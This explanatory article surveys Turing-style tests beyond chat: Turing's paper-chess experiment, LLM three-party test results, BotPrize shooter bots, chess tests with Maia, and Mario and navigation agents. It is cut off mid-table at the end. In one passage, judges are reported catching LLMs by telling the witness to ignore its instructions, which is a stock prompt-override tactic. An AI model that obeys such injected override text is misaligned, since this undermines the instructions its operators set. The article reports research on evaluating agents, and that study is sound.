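# Turing Tests Beyond Conversation: Judging Agents in Games, Markets and Physical Tasks

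## What was Turing's test, and how can it work without conversation?

In a Turing test, people judge a machine by whether they can tell its behaviour from a human's. The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed the test, and most people know it as a typed conversation in which a judge has to work out whether a person or a computer is answering. Turing's first description of the idea involved a game of chess and no conversation. Researchers have since adapted the test for programs that play video games, trade in markets, control robots or do paid work, and they still disagree about what passing or failing shows about a machine's intelligence.

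### The chess experiment of 1948

Turing described the experiment in the closing paragraph of "Intelligent Machinery", a report he wrote in 1948 for Britain's National Physical Laboratory that was not published in his lifetime. Two of the three men involved, A and C, are rather poor chess players. The third, B, operates a "paper machine", Turing's term for a person who follows a written program by hand with pencil, paper and eraser. The men use two rooms, with some way to pass moves between them, and C plays a game against either A or the paper machine. Turing wrote that C "may find it quite difficult to tell which he is playing", and added that he had already done a less tidy version of the experiment.

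Łupkowski (2019), in *Turing's 1948 'Paper Chess Machine' Test*, recounts that Turing and the economist David Champernowne designed a paper machine in 1948, a chess program called Turochamp, that each move took about half an hour to calculate, and that a record survives of the game Turing played with it against his colleague Alick Glennie. Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, later played against the program and called its moves decent. The half-hour wait would presumably have shown players that they faced a machine, and Turing wanted an operator who was both a mathematician and a chess player so that he could work the rules fairly fast. Turing gave no figures for how often anyone mistook the paper machine for a man.

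Turing also did not explain why A and C should be poor players. Łupkowski's answer is that an expert judge, C, would have recognised the machine too easily. Temtsin and Bartneck (2026), in *Turing's First Imitation Game*, focus more on A. They point out that weak players find their moves mostly by searching through possibilities, while strong players rely on recognising familiar positions. A program also searches, so a weak human plays more like a machine than a master does, and the experiment partly tests how mechanical a person can look. The studies they cite for this were published decades after Turing's report, though he did write there that intellectual activity consists mainly of search. A simpler reason may be that Turing claimed only that the machine would play "a not very bad game", so a strong A would have given himself away by winning.

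### The typed game and the jury

Two years later Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, applied the idea to conversation. He began with a parlour game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room, knows them only as X and Y, and must say which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would "decide wrongly as often" as before. He offered this question as a replacement for "Can machines think?", which he considered too meaningless to discuss.

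The interrogator may ask about almost any subject but may not ask for a practical demonstration, so a witness can boast of great strength without having to lift anything. Actions appear only as text. In one of Turing's sample exchanges, the interrogator describes a chess endgame and the witness replies with the mating move after fifteen seconds. In another, the witness takes half a minute to add two numbers and gets the sum wrong.

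Turing changed the test again for a BBC radio discussion in January 1952, *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?* (1952). A jury replaces the single interrogator and questions one hidden player, who may be a man or a machine. To pass, a machine must fool a considerable proportion of the jury, whose members should not be experts about machines. Each jury must judge many times, and sometimes the player is a man. Proudfoot (2024), in *The Turing Test*, explains that jurors afraid of looking foolish might otherwise answer "machine" every time. The 1950 judge compares two players and decides which one is the machine, whereas the judges of 1948 and 1952 face one player at a time and decide whether it is a machine. (Proudfoot has the chess judge playing both opponents, but Turing's text has him playing one or the other.) In the same broadcast, according to IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing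 Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, Turing guessed that it would be at least a hundred years before a machine stood a chance with no questions barred.

The idea of judging a machine by what it does predates Turing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, Descartes gave two certain ways to tell a machine from a person. A machine would not be able to answer sensibly whatever anyone said to it, and it would not always act well across the situations of life.

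### Looking human and performing well

All of Turing's versions are imitation tests, which an agent passes when judges, whether people or programs, cannot reliably tell its behaviour from a human's. An agent passes a performance test by achieving a result, such as winning a game, making a profit or finishing a job, whether or not it looks human. The difference is easy to miss in conversation because a chat has no score. In chess, a designer can apply both tests to the same moves by asking a judge whether a person made them and recording who won, and a program could do well on either test and badly on the other.

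Neither kind of test measures intelligence directly, so an agent that is not intelligent may pass (a false positive) and one that is may fail (a false negative). Pantsar (2025), in *Intelligence is not deception*, argues that false negatives were Turing's main concern, because he was answering critics such as the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, who warned against attributing minds to machines. Turing admitted that his own test could produce false negatives. A man pretending to be a computer would fail at once because his arithmetic is slow and inaccurate, and a machine might likewise do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a man does. Turing called this objection very strong, but replied that nobody need worry about it if a machine did manage to play the game well.

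For this reason the philosopher Jack Copeland, who edited Turing's papers, denies that Turing was defining thought. On Copeland's reading, success in the game is arguably sufficient for thinking but certainly not necessary. He compares it to breathing: anyone who breathes unaided is alive, but a person may be alive without breathing unaided. Most of the later dispute is about whether success is sufficient. Pantsar asks why the ability to deceive should count as a sign of intelligence, a question that is more pressing now that programs deceive fairly well.

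### Where the conversational test stands

The strongest evidence of that comes from Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*. They recruited 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 paid online workers. In each round, a judge typed to two witnesses at once on a split screen, one human and one machine, for up to five minutes, and then picked the one they took to be human. The machines included large language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to generate more of it, and ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. Some of the models received a "persona" prompt telling them to behave like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The others were told little more than to convince the judge they were human. The table gives the share of the 1,023 rounds in which judges picked the machine.

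| Machine | Undergraduates | Online workers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Judges comparing a real person with GPT-4.5 chose GPT-4.5 as the human nearly three times in four. Jones and Bergen also ran a version with fifteen-minute conversations, and UC San Diego's account of the work, *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, reports that models passed at that length too.

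Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues (2025), in *The Imitation Game According To Turing*, got nearly the opposite result. They played 37 games with GPT-4-Turbo as the machine and no time limit, and all but one of the judges identified it. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because GPT-4-Turbo is an older model and was told to answer formally in no more than two sentences, while Jones and Bergen's persona was a slangy twenty-year-old. The prompt matters a great deal. In Jones and Bergen's experiment, GPT-4.5 was judged human 73% of the time with its persona and 36% without it. The lack of a time limit may also have helped the judges, but the experiments differ in too many ways to say how much.

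In 61% of the games the judges made small talk, and in only 12% did they test knowledge or reasoning. They mostly explained their verdicts by citing style and the flow of the exchange. Bergen told the university that the models won by making mistakes as a person would, and that the test increasingly measures humanlikeness. If a well-chosen persona can get a program through five minutes of chat, it makes sense to ask whether a program can also pass when it has a task to do besides seeming human. Temtsin and Bartneck, going back to the chess game, suggest coding and debugging, in which people already search for solutions under strict rules and anyone can run the result.

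### Designing a test without conversation

Without conversation, the designer of a test has to decide afresh what the judge sees. Turing's typewriter hid the voice and the face. Chess notation shows only the moves and the time they take, and the timing has to be controlled too. Jones and Bergen briefly delayed each machine message according to its length and that of the message before it. In a video game, the judge might see a character's whole route through a building or only the result of a fight. This choice strongly affects how hard the test is. A judge who sees only five chess moves has very little evidence, so a crude program may pass. Proudfoot calls the chess game a restricted version of the test for much the same reason, since its judge cannot change the subject.

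The next decision is whether the judge can act on the player, as in an interactive test, or only see recorded behaviour, as in an observation-only test. Turing's chess test is interactive because the judge, C, is also the opponent and can set a trap to see whether the other player falls into it. In an early observation-only test, from 1972, psychiatrists read transcripts and tried to say whether the patient was a person or Parry, a chatbot that simulated paranoia. Temtsin and colleagues note that the doctors found this hard. In Jones and Bergen's interactive games, the most accurate judges were those who typed something bizarre or told the witness to ignore its instructions, although it is unclear whether these tricks helped or whether sharper judges happened to use them. A judge playing a game could similarly block a doorway, or behave absurdly, and watch what the other player does.

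Proudfoot observes that organisers can make the machine's task easier or harder by choosing a human player of a different age or command of the language. Builders can also affect the difficulty by choosing what kind of person the machine imitates. In 2014 a chatbot named Eugene Goostman posed as a thirteen-year-old Ukrainian boy, which may have made the judges more forgiving of its English. In chess or a shooting game, the equivalent choice is skill level. A program posing as a beginner must make a beginner's mistakes, and one posing as an expert must play well. The human and the machine also have different aims. Pantsar points out that in the usual form of the test the computer impersonates somebody while the human is just being themselves. In a game the gap can be wider, since the human is trying to win and a program built for the test is trying to look like someone who is trying to win.

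The designer also has to choose whether the judge faces one hidden player at a time or a human and a machine side by side. Jones and Bergen prefer the pair because the judge can compare the machine with an actual person instead of an imagined one, and knows that exactly one of the two is a machine. Judges in earlier three-party tests with older language models spotted the machine more than 90% of the time.

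The basic measure in a Turing test is the humanness rating, the share of judgements in which the judge calls a given player human. Organisers announced that Eugene Goostman had passed based on a prediction in Turing's 1950 paper that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of a correct identification after five minutes. Copeland objects that Turing meant this as a forecast, not a pass mark. On his reading, the machine passes if interrogators are no better at picking it out than they are at telling the man from the woman in the original parlour game.

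Most experimenters use simpler criteria. One is that judges call the machine human at least 50% of the time, the rate that guessing would produce. Another is that they call it human at least as often as they call real people human. When judges see one hidden player at a time, a machine can meet one criterion and fail the other. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, found that judges called GPT-4 human 54% of the time and real people human 67% of the time, so GPT-4 met the first criterion but not the second. In a later version of the paper, GPT-4o reached 77% against 71% for people and met both. When the judge has to choose between a human and a machine, the two ratings add up to 100%, so a machine that reaches 50% also meets the second criterion.

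Even then, "no different from 50%" is hard to establish. An ordinary significance test checks whether the data rule out guessing, and a small experiment rules out very little. GPT-4.5 without its persona won 32 of its 76 games (42%) against human witnesses in the online-worker group. That is not significantly below half (P = 0.09), so it passes. With four times as many games, the same 42% would be significantly below half, and the same program would fail. Jones and Bergen guarded against one version of this problem by including ELIZA. Their judges reliably told it from a person, which shows that they could catch a weak machine.

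A statistical test of equivalence reverses the burden of proof. The experimenter fixes a margin in advance, say ten points either side of 50%, and the machine passes only if the data are good enough to rule out a true rating below 40% or above 60%. For those 76 games the usual 90% confidence interval, treating the games as independent, runs from about 33% to 51%, so GPT-4.5 without its persona fails, and a more favourable conclusion would need more games. GPT-4.5 with its persona also fails, because judges picked it as the human 73% of the time, too often for it to count as indistinguishable from a person. Anyone who reversed every verdict would have been right nearly three times in four. An experimenter who only cares whether the machine is less convincing than a human can drop the upper limit, and the version with the persona then passes easily.

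## Can players tell a program from a human opponent?

In 2008 Philip Hingston, a computer scientist at Edith Cowan University in Perth, set up the BotPrize, a contest for programmers to write bots for the first-person shooter Unreal Tournament 2004. Each player sees an arena through the eyes of an armed character and scores by killing opponents, who return to the game within seconds. As in Turing's chess game, the judge was also an opponent, and a bot passed if the people fighting it took it for a person. Hingston's interest was mostly practical, since players enjoy a game more when their opponents seem human. He wrote in *A Turing Test for Computer Game Bots* (Hingston, 2009) that he would not take a pass as evidence of intelligence.

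### One judge, one human, one bot

The 2008 final had five judges, five human players and five bots. In each round a judge entered an arena with one human and one bot, fought both for ten minutes, and then rated each on a five-step scale from "not very humanlike bot" to human. Over five rounds every judge met every human and every bot once. The human players were computer science students of moderate skill. They played for a small cash prize and were told to play as they normally would, so they had no reason to help the judge.

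To remove obvious giveaways, Hingston made all the characters look alike, gave them random names such as "player265", and prevented anyone from typing messages. He also cut weapon damage to a fifth of normal so that judges had longer to watch. The bots still perceived the game through a stream of data about walls, items and visible players, while humans had only the screen and the sound.

To pass, a bot had to convince four of the five judges that it was human. Hingston set the mark that high because judges could call both opponents human, so a real person could in principle score 100%. No bot passed. Two convinced two judges each, and a third convinced one. All five humans had higher average ratings than any bot, although two of the humans also missed the pass mark.

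The number of kills a player made had little to do with how human it seemed. A bot called ISC had the most kills of any player in the final but came eighth out of ten for humanness. The most humanlike bot, AMIS, was a strong fighter at first, but the students at Charles University in Prague who wrote it then weakened it, so that it missed long shots and sometimes stopped moving in the middle of a fight.

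Judges gave reasons for their ratings, and they were right each time they called an opponent a bot for getting stuck on a wall or showing little aggression. They were almost always right to read aggression, good tactics and adapting to the opponent as human. Skill misled them, because they refused to believe that some of the humans could be so accurate and were fooled by bots that missed on purpose. David Fogel, an AI researcher and the only judge who was not a keen gamer, beat one of the bots and correctly identified it by reasoning that "Any human should beat me," but the same reasoning would mistake any human beginner for a bot.

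Because they were playing, judges could also run small experiments. One of them, John Wiese, found a trick for escaping opponents that worked only on that map. The humans worked it out and countered it, but the bots did not. Another judge, Cam Atkinson, made himself invisible to see who would lose track of him. A human kept following him, so he called that player a bot. Atkinson did not know that his name was still displayed above him, as it probably was in Hingston's modified game.

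For the 2009 contest, Hingston altered some weapons without telling anyone how. One froze its victim to the floor for thirty seconds, which helped only a shooter who noticed and switched to an ordinary gun. *A New Design for a Turing Test for Bots* (Hingston, 2010) reports that people adapted easily. Each bot fooled one judge, but every human again outscored every bot.

### The judging gun

The original format needed separate rooms, timed rounds and forms, so in 2010 Hingston moved the judging into the game. Humans and bots played together, and each carried a gun with two firing modes, one for bots and one for humans. A player who picked the right mode killed the target at once and earned ten points, compared with one for an ordinary kill, while a player who picked the wrong mode died and lost ten. Each player could judge each opponent only once, and both modes looked and sounded the same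 to onlookers. Each player's humanness rating came from these shots.

By 2010 the judges were judging one another, so there were no longer separate human players for comparison. Schrum, Karpov and Miikkulainen report in *UTˆ2* that all seven humans, rated from 35% to 80%, scored higher than the five bots, rated from 9% to 32%, but only two of the humans reached 50%.

By then, a bot needed a rating of 50% to win the main prize. Hingston's own argument from 2008 counts against that threshold, because judges could use the gun to call every opponent human or every opponent a bot. An ordinary person would therefore not necessarily be rated 50%.

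The gun also changed how people played. Schrum and his co-authors noticed that humans in the contest often stood back and watched other players, which is a poor strategy for winning, and that they stopped dodging when they were aiming the gun to judge an opponent. They programmed their bot to do both, since a bot could now gain by imitating a person taking part in a Turing test.

### How the 2012 winners worked

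In 2012, two bots were judged human more than half the time and shared the $7,000 prize. The Romanian computer scientist Mihai Polceanu built MirrorBot, and Jacob Schrum, Igor Karpov and Risto Miikkulainen at the University of Texas at Austin built UT^2.

Most of the time, MirrorBot behaved like a fairly conventional bot with some cosmetic changes. It followed the game's built-in network of waypoints but aimed for a random spot near each one, so its path did not look like a series of straight lines. It also looked ahead to the waypoint after next, so it seemed to anticipate the corner.

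The bot's unusual feature was that it copied players who were not attacking it. According to *The Believability Gene in Virtual Bots*, by Polceanu, Mora and colleagues, it recorded such a player's aim, movement, jumps, crouches, shots and choice of weapon, then played them back as a mirror image while keeping its distance. Before copying each action, it waited about as long as a person takes to react to something they see.

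MirrorBot treated anyone who fired a dangerous weapon at it as a threat and did not copy them. The judging gun did no damage under the 2012 rules, so a player pointing it at MirrorBot was ideal to copy. The bot therefore did its best imitation when copying the players who were judging whether it was human.

UT^2 chose its behaviour from a list ordered by priority. Getting unstuck came first, because running into a wall is an obvious sign of a bot, and fighting came well down the list. A neural network controlled its movement in combat. The team produced that network by simulated evolution, starting with very simple networks that fought the game's standard bots. They kept the networks that dealt the most damage, took the least and hit the fewest walls, then mutated these and repeated the process.

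This kind of evolution tends to produce perfect aim, which people do not have, so the team made the bot's shots less accurate when it or its target was moving and when the target was far away. They also banned moves that would look odd, such as backing into a wall. Miikkulainen said in UT Austin's account of the project that a network evolved to fight well also acted much like a human, so the team did not need to reward it for resembling one. That is only partly convincing, because the limits on aim and movement had already ruled out much of the inhuman play.

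UT^2 navigated by replaying recordings of people. The team recorded players running around each level alone, collecting items. When the bot had nobody to fight or got stuck, it followed a recorded route near its position. The team left out routes recorded during fights, because dodging looks strange when nobody is shooting. Schrum told UT Austin News, for *Artificially Intelligent Game Bots Pass the Turing Test on Turing's Centenary*, that people with a grudge will chase an enemy even when it is against their interests, and that the bot could mimic this.

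### What a rating of 52% is worth

MirrorBot had a humanness rating of 52.2% and UT^2 had 51.9%, while the human players averaged 40%. Taken at face value, these ratings mean the bots seemed more human than the human players did.

The percentages are based on few judgements. Schrum, Karpov and Miikkulainen's *BotPrize 2012 Champion* gives 23 for MirrorBot and 27 for UT^2, so 12 judgements called MirrorBot human and 14 called UT^2 human. Either bot would have dropped to 48% and missed the prize if one of those judgements had gone the other way.

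The usual 95% margin of error for a percentage is about twice the square root of p(1 − p)/n, where p is the share and n the number of judgements. With p near one half and n = 25, the margin is about 20 points either way. MirrorBot's true rating could then be anywhere from 32% to 73%, and UT^2's from 33% to 71%. Both ranges include 40%, the human average, and extend well outside the band of ten points around 50% that a strict test of equivalence would require.

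A player whom judges would call human 40% of the time in the long run would still get 12 or more "human" verdicts out of 23 about one time in six, and 14 or more out of 27 about one time in seven. Together, the two winning bots got 26 out of 50, or 52%, with a margin of error of 14 points, so 40% is still just within the range. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because a handful of judges cast all the votes, the human average has its own margin of error, and the winners were the best two of six bots.

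Miikkulainen said the result was "not a fluke". He has a point, since UT^2 had also won a warm-up contest the month before, and its rating in 2010 had been 27%. The bots had clearly improved, but the votes do not establish their lead over the human players.

### Real people mistaken for bots

The 40% is more informative about the judges, who mistook human players for bots six times out of ten, worse than chance. The table gives average ratings for three contests, counting every player equally.

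| Contest | Best bot | All bots | All humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 32% | 22% | 50% |
| 2012 | 52% | 34% | 40% |
| 2014, votes by players during the game | 20% | 13% | 17% |
| 2014, combined with votes on video clips | 47% | 38% | 42% |

The 2012 judges called humans human 40% of the time and bots human 34% of the time. If they judged equal numbers of each, about 53% of their verdicts were right, down from about 64% in 2010. They called most players of both kinds bots, even though about half the players were people and the judging gun rewarded both kinds of correct verdict equally. The most likely explanation is that one odd action was enough for a judge to call a player a bot, but no single action could prove that a player was human. People often act oddly in a shooter, especially when they are also judging.

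In the 2014 contest, players voting during the game called real people human only 17% of the time. MirrorBot, which Polceanu had not changed since 2012, had the highest in-game rating, at 20%. The final score averaged the in-game votes with votes by people who had watched clips, and no player, human or bot, reached 50% on it. MirrorBot won with 47%, about three points behind the best human and ahead of the other three. Polceanu and colleagues argue, surely rightly, that the fixed 50% line makes no sense, since none of the four people met it, and that it would be better to compare bots with the humans in the same game. They also point out that one of the maps had low gravity, so everyone spent most of the match gliding through the air and even the real people looked like bots.

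Comparing bots with humans only works if the judges can tell them apart, because any bot will match the humans if the judges are guessing. The 2008 BotPrize judges ranked all five humans above all five bots, so their verdict that the bots had failed was credible. By 2012 the judges could mostly no longer tell bots from humans, either because the bots had become so good or because the judging gun had made everyone play strangely.

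### Chess at ten seconds a move

In chess, the experimenter can control much more of what the judge sees. Eisma, Koerts and de Winter (2024), in *Turing Tests in Chess*, recruited 24 chess players at Delft University of Technology and had each play eight five-minute games online. The players always had White, and each game started at move ten from a different, roughly equal position. They thought aloud as they played, and after each game they said whether the opponent was a human or a program. They knew that this judgment was their main task and that the mix of opponents might vary.

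Each participant met four kinds of opponent twice, in a balanced order. One was a person, the same man every time, rated about 1,100 on the chess site Lichess. Another was Maia, a neural network trained on millions of games between ordinary online players to predict the move a human would make. The other two were versions of Stockfish, then the strongest chess program available. One played at full strength, far above any human, and the other at level 4 of 20, which weakens the program by making it sometimes choose an inferior move. The experimenter relayed every move after ten seconds, because an instant reply in a hard position would reveal that the opponent was a program.

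| Opponent | Games in which players called it human (of 48) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 34 | 71% |
| Maia | 33 | 69% |
| Stockfish, weakened | 18 | 38% |
| Stockfish, full strength | 12 | 25% |

Players correctly identified their opponent as a human or a program in 115 of the 192 games, or 60%. The number of games in which players judged Maia human was within one of the number for the real person. Each played only 48 games, so the margin of error on the difference is about 18 percentage points either way. Maia could still be noticeably less convincing than the real person, and a larger experiment would be needed to find out.

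Mistakes were the main cue. Players who called an opponent human mostly cited blunders, missed tactics and overlooked checkmates, while those who called full-strength Stockfish a machine cited its precision and depth. The weakened Stockfish mixed excellent moves with senseless ones, and players used words such as "strange" and "weird" more often about it than about any other opponent. Players also drew opposite conclusions from similar mistakes. Some thought a simple mistake by the human opponent came from a low-quality program, and others took the weakened Stockfish for a person because it had missed a checkmate.

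Eisma and colleagues conclude that where computers are far better than people, the test is essentially whether a program can find bad moves that resemble human ones, and not necessarily a test of its intelligence. The contrast between the two weak programs supports this, since weakening an engine was not enough and Maia did better because its errors were like human errors. McIlroy-Young and colleagues, who built Maia, report in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) that it picks the same move as the human player between 46% and 52% of the time, while the best conventional engine they tried reached 46% at most. They also found that letting Maia search ahead, which makes an engine stronger, made it worse at predicting human moves. This is somewhat at odds with Temtsin and Bartneck's suggestion that weak players resemble machines because both rely on search, since an engine's search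 evidently goes wrong in different places from a person's.

Opponent strength is a serious confound in the Delft experiment, as Eisma and colleagues acknowledge. The participants' average rating was 1,564, well above the ratings of the man and Maia, and they mostly beat both. They mostly lost to full-strength Stockfish, and did worse against the weakened version than against the man or Maia. Someone who called every opponent they beat a human and every opponent they lost to a machine would have produced much the same table. The participants' remarks about strange moves show that they used more than the result, but separating style from strength would require human and computer opponents with the same rating as the participants, and more than one human.

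Holding the clock at ten seconds a move also removed a cue that the players had expected to use. Before the experiment they said that engines answer complicated positions quickly and people slow down. Maia predicts only the move, not how long a person would take to play it. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) describes a later engine, Allie, that also learns from human games how long people think and when they resign. In *Exploring Collaboration between a language and a non-language agent*, S I, Singh and colleagues (2026) built a model that joins a language model to a chess engine and makes the blunders people make when short of time. Judges took its play for human in most trials, although they saw recorded stretches of moves and did not play against it.

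### Whether expertise helps

In the Delft study, players with higher ratings tended to recognise full-strength Stockfish more often, but they also tended to mistake Maia for a human more often. Eisma and colleagues think the stronger players were better at spotting human-like moves but did not realise that an engine could make them. Both correlations with rating were modest (about 0.4 in size), and with 24 players neither was statistically significant.

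*Assessing the Believability of Computer Players in Video Games* (2021) describes a larger test with Unreal Tournament, run by a team in Brest. Sixty members of the French AI research community each played four short one-on-one matches, against three different bots and one other participant, and said after each whether the opponent was a person. There was no judging gun, and the organisers asked them to play normally. Real people did much better than in the BotPrize. If each verdict counts as plus or minus one in the published scores, judges called the humans human about 69% of the time and the best bot about 40% of the time. This is some evidence that the low ratings of 2012 and 2014 came from the contest's format and not from the shooter genre.

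The team then compared the ten best judges, who had identified all four opponents, with the ten worst, who had got at least three wrong. The best mostly played shooting and action games and were used to many kinds of opponent, including bots and strangers. The worst preferred sports, racing and management games. Judging ability had a statistically significant link with the type of game people played, but not with how often they played. One plausible explanation is that some novices were suspicious of opponents that kept jumping for no apparent reason. Experienced players do this all the time because a jumping target is harder to hit.

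Four verdicts are too few to rank a judge reliably, however. Given the overall rates, sixty equally good judges would by chance have produced ten or eleven perfect scores and about eight people with three or more errors. The actual results were close to this, so some of the "best" judges were probably just lucky. Measuring expertise properly would require each judge to face dozens of opponents.

Asking players to judge whether an opponent is human also changes how they play. In an earlier experiment, the Brest team tried to hide the purpose by putting the question about the opponent among others about the music and the map. Eleven of the sixteen participants still guessed it, and five said they had played differently as a result. For the last experiment, the team gave players a form for reporting cheats, like those in commercial online games, and told them only that the experiment was a test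 of the form and that some players might have a way to cheat.

Ten participants each played against one person and two bots. About 85% of their reports were against bots, compared with the 67% expected from random reporting. A bot that copied its opponents, as MirrorBot did, had won the sixty-judge contest, but here it drew twice as many reports as a bot that had come third and simply played the game. The team's explanation is that a copied gesture looks like a fellow judge trying to communicate in a contest, but looks odd in an ordinary match. That explanation is still attractive, although the difference in reports is well within chance for ten people.

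At the end, the players estimated how many of their three opponents had been bots. Players who had faced two bots guessed 0.6 on average, and a control group of seven who had faced only people guessed 0.7.

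## Can people or software tell from a recording of play?

Players who have to judge their opponents play differently, so some researchers have judges watch recordings instead. In *Assessing Believability*, Togelius, Yannakakis and colleagues argue for this partly because some players in the 2010 BotPrize concentrated on judging while others concentrated on playing. Spectators can't test the player, but they can give judging their full attention, and recordings also work for single-player games.

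### Mario on video

Shaker, Togelius and colleagues helped to run the Mario AI Championship, a contest for programs that play a clone of Nintendo's *Super Mario Bros*. The player runs and jumps from left to right through a level, avoiding gaps and enemies. For the contest's 2012 Turing test track, they recorded three bots, a human expert and a human novice on three short levels (*The Turing Test Track of the 2012 Mario AI Championship*, 2013). Each of 73 judges watched two random pairs of clips online, about a minute per clip, and said which player in each pair seemed more human, or answered "both equally" or "neither".

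| Player | Times shown | Times chosen as more human | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human novice | 45 | 27 | 60% |
| VLS (bot) | 68 | 34 | 50% |
| Human expert | 60 | 27 | 45% |
| TomAgent (bot) | 54 | 16 | 30% |
| WSU-M-C (bot) | 65 | 6 | 9% |

The human expert scored slightly below the best bot, but there were too few votes to tell whether the difference was real. In the 2010 contest, 32 of 60 spectators at a games show had mistaken the only human, a fairly skilled player, for a computer. Skill seems to mislead spectators much as it misled the judges in the shooting games.

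The pairs were random, so VLS also appeared beside weaker bots and could pick up votes there. A bot's share in a contest like this depends on who else entered, so VLS's 50% does not mean that judges were guessing between it and a person.

### Crossing a map

In *Navigation Turing Test (NTT)* (2021), Devlin, Georgescu and colleagues at Microsoft and the game studio Ninja Theory narrowed the test to a single skill, navigation. They used a big-budget combat game with the fighting disabled. The player's character starts on an island, jumps across to a map of about 500 by 320 metres and runs to a target that appears at one of 16 places. Seven people who knew the map well recorded 140 runs.

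The team trained its agents by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. The agents earned reward for getting closer to the target and one point for reaching it. They lost a point for falling off the map and a hundredth of a point for every step. A "symbolic" agent received little more than its own position and the direction and distance of the target. A "hybrid" agent also received a coarse image showing how far away its surroundings were. Both agents reached the target reliably, so a judge could not identify them by failures to reach it.

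Sixty Microsoft employees acted as judges, in two groups of 30. Each judge watched ten pairs of side-by-side clips and said which clip in each pair was more likely to show a human. Six pairs showed a person and an agent, and four showed the two agents. The team matched the clips by target. It also cut the last one to three seconds from the human clips, because people had to stop moving to end the recording and judges could have learned to look for the pause.

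Judges picked out the person 84% of the time against the hybrid agent and 77% of the time against the symbolic one. When judges compared the two agents, one group chose the hybrid as more human 78% of the time and the other group 62% of the time. These results are hard to reconcile, because the hybrid seemed more human than the symbolic agent but was easier to tell from a person. The groups saw different human clips, which may explain some of the discrepancy. Devlin and his co-authors suspect that a verdict also depends on what else the judge has watched.

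Collecting human verdicts every time a developer changes an agent is slow and expensive, so the team also built software judges to predict which behaviour people would find human. Because they had too few human verdicts to train on, they trained six neural networks to identify whether a person or an agent had produced a run, then compared the networks' output with the human judges' choices. Some networks received video frames, some received only the character's positions, and one received a top-down drawing of the route.

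On runs left out of their training, the networks were right between 58% and 85% of the time. The two best used only positions, which surprised the team because the human judges had worked from video. The networks agreed with the judges just as often about pairs of a person and an agent, but this adds less than it seems to because in all twelve pairs most judges had picked the real person, so agreeing with the majority was the same as being right.

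All six networks did poorly at predicting which of two agents the judges would find more human, and some of their rankings were the reverse of the judges'. Developers need this comparison most, to find out whether a new version of an agent looks more human than the previous one. The networks probably did poorly because they had learned to separate human runs from agent runs, and their training didn't reward them for ranking agents by how human they looked.

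### An agent that passed

Two years later, a team with several of the same members built an agent to pass the test (Milani, Juliani and colleagues, 2023, *Navigates Like Me*). They looked through clips of the two older agents and found that the agents swung the camera or turned suddenly, often ran into walls, and sometimes moved too slowly. To make the new agent, they took the hybrid, added a small penalty for each of these faults, and gave it six turning angles on each side instead of three. It reached the target about as fast as the others, in roughly twelve seconds.

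The judges were paid online workers, and each saw six pairs. Fifty compared the hybrid agent with people, another fifty compared the symbolic agent with people, and 92 compared the new agent with people. An agent passed if the 95% confidence interval around the median judge's accuracy included 50%. The median judge got five out of six right for each of the older agents and three out of six for the new one, which therefore passed.

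The confidence interval for the new agent runs from 50% to 50%, and it is this narrow mostly because a judge with six questions can only score in sixths. If the questions are equally hard, the typical judge will get three right for any underlying accuracy between about 42% and 58%, so the test could easily miss a modest ability to spot the machine. When the team repeated the calculation on random sets of 50 judges, the interval averaged 44% to 63%. All 92 judges also watched the same six pairs, so the pass depends on only six of the agent's runs. Still, the fall from five right answers to three is large, and it took only a few simple changes to the reward and the controls.

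The wording of the question may have helped too. Judges had to say which clip "navigates more like a human would in the real world", which is not quite the same as asking which one a person controlled. One judge rejected a clip because a jump from that height would badly hurt someone in real life. Another chose a clip because the character bumped into a wall, as distracted players do. In a sample of 53 explanations, 11 were clearly about playing video games, two were clearly about real life, and the rest could have been either. Good players move in ways that pedestrians don't, such as running sideways, so a judge who took the question literally might have marked them down.

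Milani and her co-authors sorted 395 of the explanations by the reasons the judges gave. Judges mentioned smoothness of movement most often, followed by how the character responded to its surroundings and whether it seemed to know where it was going. Judges who got more than 80% of their answers right tended to describe human movement as smooth. Less accurate judges were more likely to treat smoothness as a sign of a machine, apparently because they expected a program to move perfectly.

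Judges gave much the same reasons whether the agent had passed or failed. They still looked for the jerkier clip after the team had trained the jerkiness out of the agent. Judges' experience with video games did not predict their accuracy. The team thinks this is because everyone has spent a lifetime watching people walk, and it expects gaming experience to matter more in a full game with fighting and tactics.

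### Agents that move in human sequences

Penalising faults works only if someone has noticed them. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Human-Like RL Agents through Trajectory Optimization with Action Quantization*, instead restricted their agents to movements like those people had made. They worked with a simulated robot hand that opens a door, hammers a nail, twirls a pen or moves a ball. For each task they had 25 recordings of a person controlling the hand. These tasks aren't games, but the judging worked the same way.

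They first cut the recordings into short overlapping sequences of eight or nine actions. A neural network then learned to represent these sequences with a codebook of only 8 or 16 entries, and to turn any entry back into a movement that suited the hand's current position. Finally, the agent learned from reward in the usual way, except that it could choose only entries from the codebook and had to carry out each whole sequence before choosing again. They added this method to three standard reinforcement learning algorithms, RLPD, SAC and IQL, and compared the results with the unmodified algorithms and with a program that copied the recordings without using reward.

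Nineteen judges took two tests. In the Turing test they saw a clip of a person beside a clip of an agent and tried to pick the person. In the ranking test they compared clips from any two of the eight players, human or machine, and picked the more humanlike player. The table also gives the share of attempts in which each agent completed its task, averaged over the four tasks.

| Player | Chosen over the real person | Chosen in the ranking test | Task success |
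|---|---|---|---|
| Person | – | 74% | – |
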